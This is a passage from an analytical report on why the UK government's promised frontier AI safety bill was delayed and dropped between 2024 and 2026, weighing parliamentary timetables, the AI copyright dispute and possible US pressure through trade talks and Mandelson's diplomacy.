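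Lord Duncan asked Kendall what she would do if the United States as a whole pushed back against British conditions on American AI companies. She had just cited Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Ministers had warned that if it broke British law, Ofcom, the communications regulator, could fine it up to 10 per cent of its relevant worldwide revenue or have it blocked in Britain. Kendall replied that she did not believe in "a blanket approach" and could offer only Grok as an example. Her stand over Grok counts against the idea that ministers would do nothing to annoy a powerful American. But she was enforcing an existing law against one company, and she avoided the question about the American government.

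### A direct question about the change of policy

Peers tried to get an explanation in a debate on 4 June 2026, three weeks after that King's Speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Watson, a Labour peer, hoped that Lloyd would explain why ministers had dropped their commitment to bind the developers of the most powerful models. Clement-Jones called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Baroness Alexander, also Labour, suggested the reason was that the UK "fears impeding growth and points to Europe", and asked when the consultation would open.

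Lloyd's speech covered regulatory experiments, letters to 19 regulators, AI in defence and the work of AISI, but not the change of policy. Lord Harper, a Conservative, pointed out that seven minutes remained and asked her why the policy had changed. She replied that AI was a general-purpose technology and that regulators understood their own sectors, and said "that is the reason" for regulating at the point of use.

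Lloyd's argument that AI is a general-purpose technology and that regulators understand their sectors supports the policy, but it does not explain why the policy changed. Both points were also true in 2024, and ministers made them in 2025 while still promising a law for frontier models. Lloyd did not explain why frontier models were no longer an exception.

Harper had made this easier for her by describing the original promise as a cross-sector law, in line with the title of the debate. Labour had promised a law for a handful of developers. The expertise of individual regulators is a good argument against one set of AI rules for the whole economy, but it has little bearing on whether a company should have to submit a new model for testing before anyone has used it.

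Kendall appeared before the Commons committee again on 8 July, in Starmer's last weeks. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), has 105 numbered questions, and neither Kendall nor the MPs raised the frontier AI bill. She did call the legislative process "unbelievably and probably unacceptably slow", citing the eight years that the Online Safety Act had taken. Her remark lends some support to the idea that Westminster is bad at making technology law, but it was not about the frontier AI bill, which never reached Parliament.

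### How much the silence counts

In these hearings, debates and written answers, including Kendall's two hearings in 2026, no minister confirmed or denied that Washington had influenced the bill. Kyle and Starmer are not known to have done so elsewhere, but both spoke in public so often that one of them may have in an interview or a Commons exchange.

Only Vallance was asked directly about Trump's effect on the bill, which explains much of this silence. Lloyd was asked about big technology companies and the change of policy, Narayan about Britain's closeness to America, and Kendall about American resistance to British rules. None of them had to confirm or deny the claim the Guardian had published.

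Ministers also rarely disclose diplomatic motives. If they had delayed the bill for Trump's sake, admitting it would have embarrassed them at home and shown Washington that pressure worked, so we would expect them to stay silent. But silence is nearly as likely under the other explanations. A minister whose bill was late for mundane reasons might still avoid a flat "no" when asked about Trump's influence, because it could produce a headline about Britain defying him. And if companies had talked ministers out of the bill, ministers would be unlikely to volunteer that.

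Convention requires ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament to offer their resignation, so a false denial carries a risk that an evasive answer does not. If Vallance had told Pearce that the repeal had made no difference, that would therefore have been evidence against the Trump explanation. His not saying so is only weak evidence for it, given how early the exchange was and how cautious he was about America in general.

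Officials sometimes talked openly about American pressure. In the July 2026 hearing, Mian defended Britain's pharmaceutical deal with the US by telling MPs that investment in Britain would have been at risk without it. But his candour about medicines is a poor guide to what ministers would have said about AI. The government had signed the pharmaceutical deal and had to justify it to MPs, who were asking what it would cost the health service. Ministers would have had no such agreement to defend if they had privately decided to hold back a bill.

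It is more surprising that ministers did not give economic growth as the reason. They talked about growth constantly and proudly, and in March 2025 DSIT had said that its AI proposals would encourage investment. Yet when Harper asked why the policy had changed, Lloyd did not say that the promised law would have driven companies away, possibly because she had already agreed in the same debate that regulation and growth were "not a trade-off". Narayan had made a similar point to the human rights committee. After taking that position, ministers could not easily say that they had given up a safety law for growth, even if they had.

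## Was the bill already late for reasons within Westminster?

The frontier AI bill began to slip months before Donald Trump won the American presidential election on 5 November 2024. Ministers had not reserved a place for it in Parliament's timetable or settled what it should contain. In 2025 they also had a long dispute with the House of Lords over AI and copyright. These problems could have delayed the bill under any American president, but they explain some of the missed dates much better than others. They are weakest as an explanation for the delay in the spring of 2025, just after the Guardian published its report.

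### Before the American election

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the government said only that it would "seek to establish" legislation on the most powerful AI models. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected a bill. The government's programme contained more than 35 other bills, according to NDTV, and a listed bill has a much stronger claim on parliamentary time than a proposal only mentioned in the speech. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the government did list bills on data protection and cyber security, although the King mentioned neither.

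Other bills therefore had priority over the AI bill while Joe Biden was still president. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, suggests that ministers may have feared losing investment from overseas companies, particularly American ones, that could easily go elsewhere. If so, concern about American companies affected the bill from the start, before Trump took office.

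The Financial Times reported after the general election that ministers expected to release the bill before the end of 2024, according to a summary by TipRanks. On 14 October Feryal Clark, the AI minister at the time, said in a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that the government would launch "a full public consultation shortly" and use it to improve its proposals before presenting them to Parliament. The government's later consultation on AI and copyright ran for ten weeks. If Clark's department, DSIT, had opened one of the same length the day after her answer, it would have closed on Christmas Eve. Ministers would have had to shorten or drop the consultation to introduce the bill before Christmas, so their date was already very hard to meet before the US election.

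Peter Kyle appeared before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on the afternoon of 5 November 2024, while Americans were still voting. The transcript, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024), shows that when the chair asked him to begin with his priorities, he talked about digital government, economic growth, research funding and AI in hospitals, but not the bill. It came up much later, when Lord Strasburger reminded him of the manifesto. Kyle then outlined the short bill, but he gave no date and did not mention a consultation.

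The next day, hours after Trump's victory, Kyle told the Financial Times conference that the law would come in 2025. Linklaters, another law firm, understood him to mean that he would introduce the bill that year, so he had publicly dropped the Christmas date. He is very unlikely to have changed the timetable overnight, and Clark's answer had already made the earlier date unrealistic. Trump's victory therefore can't explain why ministers missed it.

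### Between the election and the inauguration

Ministers kept promising the bill after Trump won. On 21 November Patrick Vallance told the Lords that the government would launch "an extensive consultation" as part of it, according to Parallel Parliament. On 3 December Kyle described the short bill to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, again without giving a date. Earlier in that hearing, Chi Onwurah had asked what MPs should hold him to account for delivering in six months' time. According to the committee's transcript, he mentioned research funding, the use of technology across government, and giving citizens more control over public services, but not the AI bill, which suggests that he didn't expect much progress on it by June.

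A week later Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, then a DSIT minister, said the next steps on AI legislation "may be not this side of Santa". At almost the same time, another minister said that much of the documentation was ready and only needed "sufficient attention" (Krupa, 2024, *UK AI legislation could slip into 2025, minister suggests*).

The government then made two written commitments in the fortnight before Trump took office. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2025) dates the first, a reply to the Commons committee's report on AI, to 10 January. In it, ministers promised to consult shortly on "highly targeted" legislation, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. Clark had said "shortly" three months earlier. On 13 January, in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (UK government, 2025), ministers finally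 gave a date for the consultation, spring 2025.

| What slipped | When ministers revealed it | Stage in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| The bill got no place on the government's list | 17 July 2024 | Biden in office, election ahead |
| Introduction moved from late 2024 to 2025 | 6 November 2024 | Day after the vote |
| The consultation promised in October moved towards 2025 | December 2024 | Trump elected but not in office |
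| The consultation moved to spring 2025 | 13 January 2025 | A week before the inauguration |
| Spring passed without a consultation, and summer without a bill | February to July 2025 | Trump in office |

Trump had campaigned on scrapping Biden's executive order on AI, so ministers knew roughly what to expect when they set a date for the consultation a week before he took office. But the commitments may mean less than they seem to. A promise to consult commits ministers to little, and departments often take weeks to clear a written response, so the wording could reflect what ministers thought in November. Ritchie and colleagues record that Keir Starmer, introducing the action plan on the same day as the commitments, wrote that Britain "will test AI long before we regulate", which a prime minister in a hurry to pass an AI law would be unlikely to write.

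The bill had already missed several dates before Trump took office on 20 January, and ministers were late with the consultation that should have come before it. This weakens the Trump explanation, because a bill that was already slipping could miss another date without a new cause. Trump would be the obvious explanation if the timetable had held until he took office and slipped only afterwards.

The earlier lateness doesn't refute the Trump explanation, because the delay changed after the inauguration. Until then, ministers had replaced each missed date with another, and the consultation had moved by about six months at most. Afterwards, they missed their own written date for the consultation, then put off the bill by at least a year, and eventually stopped giving dates. The delays in the two periods could have had different causes. The earlier lateness may also have made the bill more vulnerable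 to what came next. If DSIT had published its proposals in October 2024, companies and campaigners would have replied before Trump took office, and ministers would have found it harder to let the plan fade. If the earlier lateness did matter in this way, slow work in Westminster and Trump's return were both necessary for what happened.

### Proposals that ministers had not settled

Nobody had written the companies' commitments as law, so the drafting was harder than Kyle made it sound when he told the Commons committee that he was "merely" putting an existing code into law. At the Seoul summit, developers had promised to adopt safety frameworks that would keep the risks from their models to tolerable levels, according to Ritchie and colleagues. To turn that into a legal duty, someone has to define a tolerable risk, decide who judges it and set a penalty for getting it wrong. The drafters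 would also have had to decide how far a British law could reach, because the companies included Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up.

Ministers also had to define the models the law would cover. In January 2025 they still planned to consult on this, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The EU had set a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used to train a model. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold when the EU proposed it, but more exceed it each year as developers use more computing power. Vallance told the Lords that the British law would focus on "those systems that are coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today", which are harder still to define. The Tony Blair Institute warned that experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing and did not know how best to test future systems.

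Ministers gave different answers about whether testing would be compulsory, which was the main point of the short bill, and this would have made the clause hard to draft. On 5 November Kyle promised peers "a compulsion". On 21 November, when peers asked about mandatory safety testing, Vallance said he thought the voluntary model was "the correct one", though he promised binding requirements in the same speech. He may have meant only that AISI should stay on good terms with the companies. But in January the government also said that putting AISI on a statutory footing would strengthen its role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers.

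Ministers were also vague about AISI. In *UK consultation on AI legislation will kick off ‘shortly,’ minister says*, Hersey (2024) thought Clark's October answer was a step back from the promise to give the institute legal status, because Clark wrote only that the law would strengthen its role. Kyle and Vallance restored the promise in November, but that month Taylor Wessing still found "mixed messages" about it. The firm also reported suggestions that the law might extend to the public sector, which Kyle's two measures did not cover.

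This supports the view that DSIT did not have a bill ready to introduce in late 2024, whatever the Guardian's sources meant by a draft, but it doesn't show that the department couldn't produce one. Officials had worked on AI legislation under the Conservatives, and Taylor Wessing thought much of the work might already have been done when Labour took office. The unnamed minister in Krupa's report complained only that the work was waiting for attention, not that it was too hard. The minister may have meant the prime minister's attention, or may only have wanted to avoid publishing just before Christmas, when few people would notice. On either reading, the bill was a low priority that December.

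### Was there time in Parliament?

The session that began in July 2024 was unusually long. The next one did not open until 13 May 2026, almost 22 months later. But the list of bills was not unusually long. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* counts 37 in the programme for the following session, about as many as in 2024. Over the session as a whole, Parliament therefore had more time than usual for legislation.

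The pressure on DSIT was greater, because a department has only so many ministers and lawyers to take bills through Parliament. Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* noted at the time that DSIT already had two digital bills, on data and on cyber security. The data bill became the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered digital identity, health records and a map of underground pipes and cables, among other things. Ministers had good reason to put it first. The EU was due to review in June 2025 whether personal data could continue to flow freely to Britain, and Kyle told the Commons committee that the EU wanted to see the legislation passed. The bill was already proving difficult by then, and Kyle told Onwurah that peers had just tabled 230 amendments.

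Kyle told the Lords committee that he had a classified briefing on his first day as secretary of state. Within a couple of days, he asked the leader of the House, who manages the government's business in the Commons, for an additional bill, on cyber security. He got it in time for the King's Speech. A minister who wanted a law badly enough could therefore find room for it, and Kyle did not describe making a similar request for the AI bill.

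Yet the cyber security bill did not reach Parliament until November 2025, some 16 months after the King's Speech. It was on the list, a minister thought it urgent, and there is no sign that Trump objected to it. If even that bill took so long, the failure to introduce an unlisted AI bill by the summer of 2025 is not remarkable in itself. This comparison supports the view that Westminster is simply slow better than any general remark about crowded timetables. It is weaker support for the later period, because the cyber security bill was eventually introduced.

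A crowded timetable can also be an excuse, since ministers decide what goes into it. When they say there was no time for a bill, they often mean that they preferred other bills. If lack of time had been the only obstacle to the AI bill, ministers should have given it priority in the new session in May 2026, but they left it out. This is not conclusive, because they might have changed their minds for new reasons in the meantime. Still, lack of time cannot be the main reason for a delay that continued after the timetable had been cleared. Ministers didn't claim that it was, although that would have been an easy and inoffensive answer when MPs and peers asked about the bill.

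Supporters of the bill could add that a short one should have needed very little time. Kyle had described only two measures, Labour had a large majority in the Commons, and by convention the Lords do not vote down a bill that carries out a manifesto promise. This is good evidence that Parliament could have fitted the bill in, but weaker evidence that the bill would have passed quickly. The convention does not stop peers from amending a bill, and by 2025 many of them had an amendment on AI that they were keen to pass.

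### How copyright got into the bill

Developers train AI models on large amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright, and British law was unclear on when they needed permission. Writers, musicians and publishers wanted to control the use of their work, be paid for it, and know which works each company had used. Developers wanted access to as much good material as possible. The Conservatives had already failed to settle this dispute, Pinsent Masons reports. In 2023 they backed away from a plan to make the law more favourable to developers, and their later attempt to broker a voluntary code collapsed.

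Copyright was already linked to the AI bill before Trump's election. At Labour's conference in September 2024, Clark said she was "in the process of bringing forward legislation" on the use of copyright works to train AI, according to Taylor Wessing. She then explained that she was holding round-table talks, which might lead to an agreement by the end of the year and either a new law or a change to an existing one. The talks produced no agreement, and on 17 December DSIT announced a formal consultation (*AI and Copyright Consultation*, 2024).

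Peers did not want to wait for the results, so they used the data bill, already before them, to try to make developers disclose the copyright works in their training data. Both Houses must agree on the same text before a bill can become law. The Commons, where Labour had its majority, removed the peers' clause, and the Lords sent back new versions of it. Kyle was in the Commons on 22 May 2025 to deal with another version, numbered 49D, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). Ministers argued that copyright needed its own legislation, separate from the data bill.

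The standoff ended in June. The peers did not get their copyright reforms, but the resulting law obliges the government to do more work on the question, according to Pinsent Masons. Ministers had nine months to publish a report and an assessment of the economic effects. While the two Houses were still arguing, the Guardian reported that Kyle now planned to deal with copyright in the comprehensive bill.

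The most likely explanation is that the fight over the data bill changed Kyle's mind about what a short AI bill would involve. A bill's subject limits the amendments that members can attach to it, so in 2024 he could hope that a narrow bill would stay narrow. But a bill that imposed duties on the developers of powerful models would have been an obvious place to add a duty to disclose their training data, and after May 2025 he had good reason to expect peers to try again to add one. He had also been telling them that copyright belonged in another law, so he needed one to point to. Kyle doesn't appear to have explained his decision publicly in these terms, but the order of events fits this explanation.

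Kyle's decision to add copyright to the bill was also enough to cause the delay of at least a year that Tech Monitor described, whether or not he gave any thought to Washington. It made sense for ministers to wait for their own copyright report before legislating, and if they did, they could not introduce a combined bill much before the spring of 2026, when the session was due to end.

Kyle did not have to add copyright to the bill. He could have introduced the short bill and fought the peers again, or planned separate bills for safety and copyright. A wider bill was politically useful because it let him keep promising a law without publishing one. Anyone who wanted to wait and see what Trump would do, or who no longer wanted to regulate AI companies, could have used the copyright dispute as cover. Later events give this suspicion some support. The government published its report and impact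 assessment, according to its page on *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, but Osborne Clarke found no plan to legislate on copyright and AI in the King's Speech of May 2026, and the speech contained none on safety either. The combined plan had failed, but that doesn't show that Kyle was insincere when he made it. By then he had been out of the job for eight months, and his successors had inherited a dispute that two governments had failed to resolve.

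### The consultation that never opened

Neither Parliament's timetable nor the copyright dispute easily explains the missing consultation. DSIT could have published its proposals without using time in either House. It also didn't need to settle the bill's contents first, since governments often consult because they haven't decided. Uncertainty about which models to cover or whether testing should be compulsory would have been another reason to consult.

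DSIT was clearly able to run a consultation. On 21 November 2024 Vallance told the Lords that one on copyright would begin "shortly", and the department launched it 26 days later. Clark had said on 14 October that the AI bill consultation would also begin shortly, but it never opened.

Perhaps the same officials were working on copyright and the AI bill, or ministers did not want to run two AI consultations at once. Either could reasonably explain the silence in December and January. But the copyright consultation closed on 25 February 2025, and the government had promised the consultation on the bill for the spring, so neither reason should have delayed it.

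A consultation on a sensitive subject needs the agreement of other departments and Downing Street, and a nearly finished paper can wait a long time for it. This may be what the minister in December meant by "sufficient attention". If so, the bill was held up inside Westminster, but we still don't know why. The Treasury might have worried about investment and Downing Street about Trump, or their ministers might have had more urgent work.

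By 13 January 2025 DSIT had much of the paperwork and a published date. Nobody is known to have been planning a comprehensive bill yet, so copyright was not a reason to hold back. Over the next few months, ministers either decided not to publish or made no decision. Trump took office during that time, but ministers were also under increasing pressure to show economic growth, and Kyle was meeting the companies that the bill would have regulated.

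## Did Washington ask for a delay, or did ministers anticipate its reaction?

Nobody has produced evidence that an American official asked Britain to delay the frontier AI bill in 2025, or even mentioned the bill. This counts against the claim that Washington requested the delay, but ministers could have held the bill back because of American politics without being asked. On 13 January, ministers promised to consult in the spring, and on 24 February the Guardian reported the delay. In the six weeks between, Trump returned to office and British ministers changed the way they talked about AI abroad.

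### Three kinds of American influence

The simplest case is an explicit request, in which an American official learns of the bill, objects to it, and asks a British minister or diplomat to drop or postpone it.

Ministers could also have delayed the bill because of how they expected Washington to react, even if Washington had said nothing to them about it. This is influence by anticipated reaction. A minister who fears a tariff, or just a cold reception for the prime minister at the White House, may decide to delay an AI bill.

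Ministers may instead have been waiting to see what rules the United States adopted. American developers could comply with a British testing law more easily if it resembled an American one. A government might wait for that reason even if it did not fear Trump.

| Kind of influence | Trace in Washington | Trace in London | What should happen to the bill later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | A note of the request, and perhaps public complaints | A record of the request and an instruction to DSIT | It stays on hold until Washington relents |
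| Anticipated reaction | None | Advice on how Washington would take the bill | It returns if ministers stop expecting trouble |
| Waiting for American rules | Perhaps talks about common standards | Comparisons of British plans with American policy | It returns once American policy is clear |

If ministers delayed the bill because they anticipated Washington's reaction, we would expect to find no record in Washington of a request for delay. We would expect the same if Trump had no effect on the bill, so any evidence that distinguishes the two explanations has to come from London.

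### Paris and Munich

On 11 February 2025 JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that foreign governments were reportedly considering "tightening the screws on US tech companies", and warned that "America cannot and will not accept that", the Law Gazette reported. He singled out EU laws, but the Law Gazette expected British ministers to take the warning seriously too, and the short bill gave them good reason to.

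The speech is the best public evidence that ministers anticipated Washington's reaction, because it gave them a specific reason to expect trouble. But it can't have started the bill's problems, because on the same day Patrick Vallance told MPs that there was no bill, only discussions about one.

Britain and the United States both refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China and 59 other countries signed. The American delegation gave no reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. Taken at face value, this is close to the opposite of Vance's objection, since Britain complained that the declaration was too weak on the risks that AISI studies.

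The declaration also had little to do with testing frontier models. Critch and Luke say signatories promised to widen access to digital technology, prevent a few companies from dominating the market, and develop AI sustainably. Britain could have refused to sign and still introduced the short bill the next month. The official reason is hard to accept as the whole story, because a government loses very little by signing a vague declaration. Ministers may not have wanted to stand apart from Washington three weeks after Trump's inauguration, although Critch and Luke think the growth agenda is enough to explain the refusal.

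Three days later, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do. He seems to have had American listeners in mind when he said that its staff were "not looking into freedom of speech" and did not decide what counted as bias. Nobody in Britain had seriously proposed that they should, but the Trump administration cared a great deal about free speech. Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) notes that Vance had even linked American support for NATO to Europe's respect for it.

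AISI's work changed much less than its name. Kyle said that it would keep studying chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and the loss of human control over AI, which he called potentially "catastrophic". He also announced a new team on criminal misuse and told AISI to test models from any country. The renaming therefore looks more like an attempt to protect AISI by describing it in terms that Americans would accept than an attempt to please Washington by giving up on AI safety.

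Kyle did not mention the bill in Munich. He assured his audience that testing was "not a barrier to market access", which could also have been true of a legal duty merely to submit models for testing. But ten weeks earlier he had told MPs why the institute needed a law, and Munich was an obvious place to repeat the argument.

Papers the government released in 2026 show that Peter Mandelson had influenced the speech. On 8 February he advised Kyle to put "more positive language about AI up front", ahead of the passages on security, according to Whannel's BBC report, *Key messages between Mandelson and ministers*. Kyle replied that he would act on the advice, and he told the conference that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". So the incoming ambassador to Washington could quickly change how the technology secretary presented AI policy. But this advice was about tone. Kyle's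 draft already contained the material on security, and Whannel reports nothing from Mandelson about the institute's name or the bill.

### Mandelson's technology partnership

The Guardian's February article said that Mandelson was working on proposals to attract American AI investment. On 26 February he emailed Downing Street a document about the plan, by then called the "US-UK Economic Technology Partnership", and suggested that officials share it with Starmer, according to papers published by the UK Government. He called the document a "further explainer", so Downing Street had probably seen an earlier one. His covering email did not describe the partnership's terms.

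Starmer met Trump at the White House the next day. The Guardian's sources had already said that the bill had slipped, so the meeting cannot have caused the delay, but preparing for it might have. A government about to offer Trump a technology partnership would not want to publish plans to regulate American AI companies in the same week, and a minister could have worked that out without advice.

Mandelson promoted Britain partly on its approach to regulation. In July he told reporters that the country could regulate technology in a "friendly way" because it no longer had to follow EU law, but that it would still regulate responsibly and was conscious of online harms, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025). In his farewell email that September he called the partnership "my personal pride and joy", according to the campaign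 group Foxglove's *UK Government must disclose Mandelson’s role in UK-US tech deal* (2026). He therefore had a motive to discourage a law that might annoy American developers, but no public evidence shows that he tried to.

Kyle moved to the business department in September 2025 and within days went to Washington to discuss the partnership's section on AI with two of Trump's technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan, according to MLex's *UK, US officials meet to discuss AI, tech and trade* (2025). He had promised to bind American AI companies by law and was now negotiating with their government on trade. This reflects his change of job more than it explains why he had missed his own dates for the bill earlier in the year.

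### The trade talks

Ministers had reason to fear US tariffs in 2025. In February, Trump issued a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations "discriminate" against American companies, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Washington had made that complaint about Britain's digital services tax, even though the tax applies to large companies from any country, and it could have made the same complaint about the frontier AI bill.

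Britain and the United States reached a trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal, on 8 May. It left a 10 per cent American tariff on most British goods but reduced the higher rates Trump had announced for cars and aircraft parts, according to BritishAmerican Business' *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*. The two governments said only that they intended to work together on digital trade. Armstrong's *US-UK tech deal falls short*, an opinion column in City AM, says the agreement brought no breakthrough on AI regulation.

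The US-UK trade deal disappointed American lobbyists. Americans for Tax Reform's *US UK trade deal disappoints, fails to tackle UK's discriminatory taxes* objects that Britain kept its digital services tax and its competition law for large technology companies. The Disruptive Competition Project, an American industry site, wanted future talks to produce a "do-no-harm approach towards digital regulation", under which governments would weigh the cost to innovation before proposing new rules. Such a promise could have covered the frontier AI bill, but the industry's wishes are not evidence of what American negotiators asked for.

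If ministers had been holding back the short bill only until they had a trade agreement, they could have introduced it in May. Instead, Kyle turned to the comprehensive bill. But the agreement hadn't removed the risk. Most British exports still faced tariffs, and the two governments had yet to implement much of the agreement, so a cautious minister could have kept waiting.

### What Britain signed in September

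Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The deal's text, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing but does not mention a British AI bill.

One item in the memorandum's section on AI bears directly on regulation. The governments intended to work on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and on helping people and businesses adopt American and British AI. The memorandum doesn't define "pro-innovation", and British ministers had used the term for years, including to describe plans to regulate. Kyle could have argued that the short bill was pro-innovation, and an American official could have replied that no new law on developers could be called that.

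The memorandum is much more specific about nuclear energy than about AI. The governments set targets of two years for reviewing reactor designs and one year for licensing sites, and aimed for "harmonized" regulation of fusion. They could have written something similar for AI if they had agreed on it, but they set no deadline for changing AI rules and did not promise to align them or to refrain from new ones. The memorandum is also non-binding, and either side can end it with written notice.

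The governments also promised closer work between AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on measuring what the most advanced models can do. The Trump administration said in the White House announcement *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" this partnership. Washington evidently did not object to AISI testing American models with the companies' consent, but the text does not show how it would have viewed a law requiring them to allow testing.

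Sarah Cameron, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*, saw an "apparent disconnect" between the deal's omissions and Britain's own AI action plan, which had said that innovation must come with ways of checking that AI is safe. She also thought Britain was trying to find a middle way, and pointed out that AISI had since built an international coalition on AI alignment with Canada, Amazon and Anthropic.

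Britain signed the memorandum after the short bill had missed its dates, so the memorandum can't explain those delays, but it might help to explain why ministers later stopped promising a law. They had told Trump that Britain had a "pro-innovation" regulatory regime, and it would have been awkward to announce a new law for American developers that winter.

The deal also bears on whether ministers were waiting for American rules. Waiting made sense in February, when Trump had just revoked the order that other governments had treated as America's blueprint, and Chatham House thought the American safety institute's future was in doubt. Vallance's remark about bespoke rules also fits this explanation. But Chatham House concluded that Britain and the EU should take the lead while Washington was absent. By September, the American institute had a new name, a mission and a formal agreement to develop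 standards with AISI. If ministers had been waiting only for that kind of clarity, they should then have returned to the bill, but they moved further away from it.

### The price of reviving the deal

The memorandum was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, which let Washington use cooperation on technology as leverage in the trade dispute, and it soon did. By December 2025 the talks had stalled, and ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* names the digital services tax and the Online Safety Act as likely reasons. Kirkwood adds British restrictions on American farm products.

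Kirkwood reports that talks resumed in February 2026 but remained stuck on the tax and online safety. In August, Andy Burnham's new government said it was willing to discuss the tax, reportedly with a view to replacing it once there was a global alternative. Campaign groups urged Burnham not to trade the tax away. Kirkwood asks whether Britain will give up its power to regulate technology in return for closer ties with Washington, and doubts that it would gain much. Companies had already abandoned some of the investments they announced alongside the deal.

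Kirkwood is right that the arrangement gives Washington repeated chances to ask for concessions. Until the deal is finished, American negotiators could seek changes to any British technology law, including a new one. But Kirkwood's main examples are a tax and a law that Britain already had. The reported disputes are the best guide to what Washington wanted, and they did not include the frontier AI bill. American negotiators may have had no objection to it, or they may have seen no point in attacking a bill that Britain had stopped promising.

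### The bill and the Mandelson papers

Starmer removed Mandelson as ambassador in September 2025 over his association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The following February, the Commons ordered the government to publish papers about the appointment, including his messages to ministers and officials. The main release, the Cabinet Office's *Return to an Address of the Honourable the House of Commons* (2026), came out in June and runs to about 1,500 pages. If Washington had asked for a delay through the embassy, these papers would be a natural place to look for evidence.

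No American request to delay the bill has come to light. Neither Whannel's summary nor *The Mandelson Papers*, an anonymous online index to the release, mentions the bill. Both concentrate on gossip and scandal, so they could have missed a line about its delay. The index quotes a briefing for Starmer's meeting with Trump, which listed the current issues as "Chagos and tariffs" and recorded that the Americans had "made certain asks" about the Chagos Islands, where the two countries share a military base. If the quotation is accurate, officials wrote down at least some American requests, and the censors did not remove all of them.

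On 21 February 2025 Mandelson sent Downing Street's communications director a paper that included a table of American and British positions, issue by issue. Asterisks have replaced every entry, including the names of the issues. The Cabinet Office used asterisks for cuts made to protect national security or international relations, which it had agreed with Parliament's intelligence committee. An American objection to a British bill could easily be cut to protect international relations.

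The search also had gaps. The Cabinet Office left out diplomatic telegrams and briefing materials. It asked mainly for Mandelson's exchanges with ministers, senior advisers and top officials, but more junior staff do most of the work on a bill. Mandelson refused to hand over information from his own phone. The government is withholding further papers until the police finish an investigation.

The contents lists show that he was in regular contact with the people responsible for the bill. He met Kyle on 29 January 2025 and emailed him three times in March, just after the Guardian's report. The Cabinet Office also lists emails on 1 June with Emran Mian, then a senior DSIT official, and a meeting with Vallance in July. The lists include names and dates but no subjects, and an ambassador working on a technology partnership would have had many other things to discuss with DSIT.

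In June 2025 the British embassy in Washington wanted to warn London about American reactions before ministers made announcements, and Downing Street took this seriously. James Roscoe, Mandelson's deputy, complained to Downing Street that the embassy had not seen an announcement beforehand. He asked to see such texts in advance "so we can advise how it will land here", according to the UK Government papers. Starmer's private secretary for foreign affairs, replying to a related message from Mandelson, agreed that the matter was "extremely important". The papers black out the subject of the announcement, and nothing connects it to AI. Similar advice about the AI bill would be good evidence for the Trump explanation, but nobody has found any.

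### Was an unwritten bill cheaper to give up?

Starmer's government kept the digital services tax and the Online Safety Act, both of which Washington had publicly attacked by name. If ministers could withstand tariff threats over those measures, it is odd that they would abandon a modest testing law that no American official had publicly criticised.

Britain's decision to keep the tax is good evidence that it did not give Trump whatever he wanted, but weaker evidence about the bill, because keeping a law is easier than passing one. The tax raises about £800 million a year, according to ITPro, and abolishing it would have lost that revenue and made Washington's influence obvious. Even so, Kirkwood reports that Starmer almost cut it in exchange for lower tariffs. The frontier AI bill raised no money and nobody relied on it, so ministers could stop work on it without a vote or an announcement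 while still promising to pass it.

The plan to make companies take down fake news was also not yet law when Downing Street reportedly shelved it in April 2025 to protect the trade talks. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the fake news plan touched on free speech, which mattered far more to Trump's circle than model testing did. But the cases suggest that the survival of existing laws is weak evidence about what happened to planned ones.

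Treating the bill as an easy concession has two problems. Keeping it would also have been fairly easy, since the leading developers had already agreed to the testing it would have required. And a concession is useful in a negotiation only if the other side knows about it. If Washington had never raised the bill, Britain could not have expected lower tariffs in return for dropping it. Even without a bargain, ministers might have held the bill back because they expected it to start a new argument.

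However, a minister who was worried about investment or had lost interest could have put off an unwritten bill just as easily, so the ease of delay doesn't show that Trump was the reason.

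## Did the growth agenda or company lobbying hold the bill back?

Ministers sought AI investment from their first weeks in office, including from companies that the frontier AI bill would have regulated. They may have decided on their own that a law would reduce investment in Britain, or the companies may have persuaded them to hold the bill back. The evidence for the first explanation comes mostly from published plans and speeches, but ministers were still presenting the bill as good for growth in January 2025, which weakens that explanation. The evidence for the second shows that AI companies had easy access to ministers, but not that they changed ministers' minds about the bill.

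### What Clifford recommended

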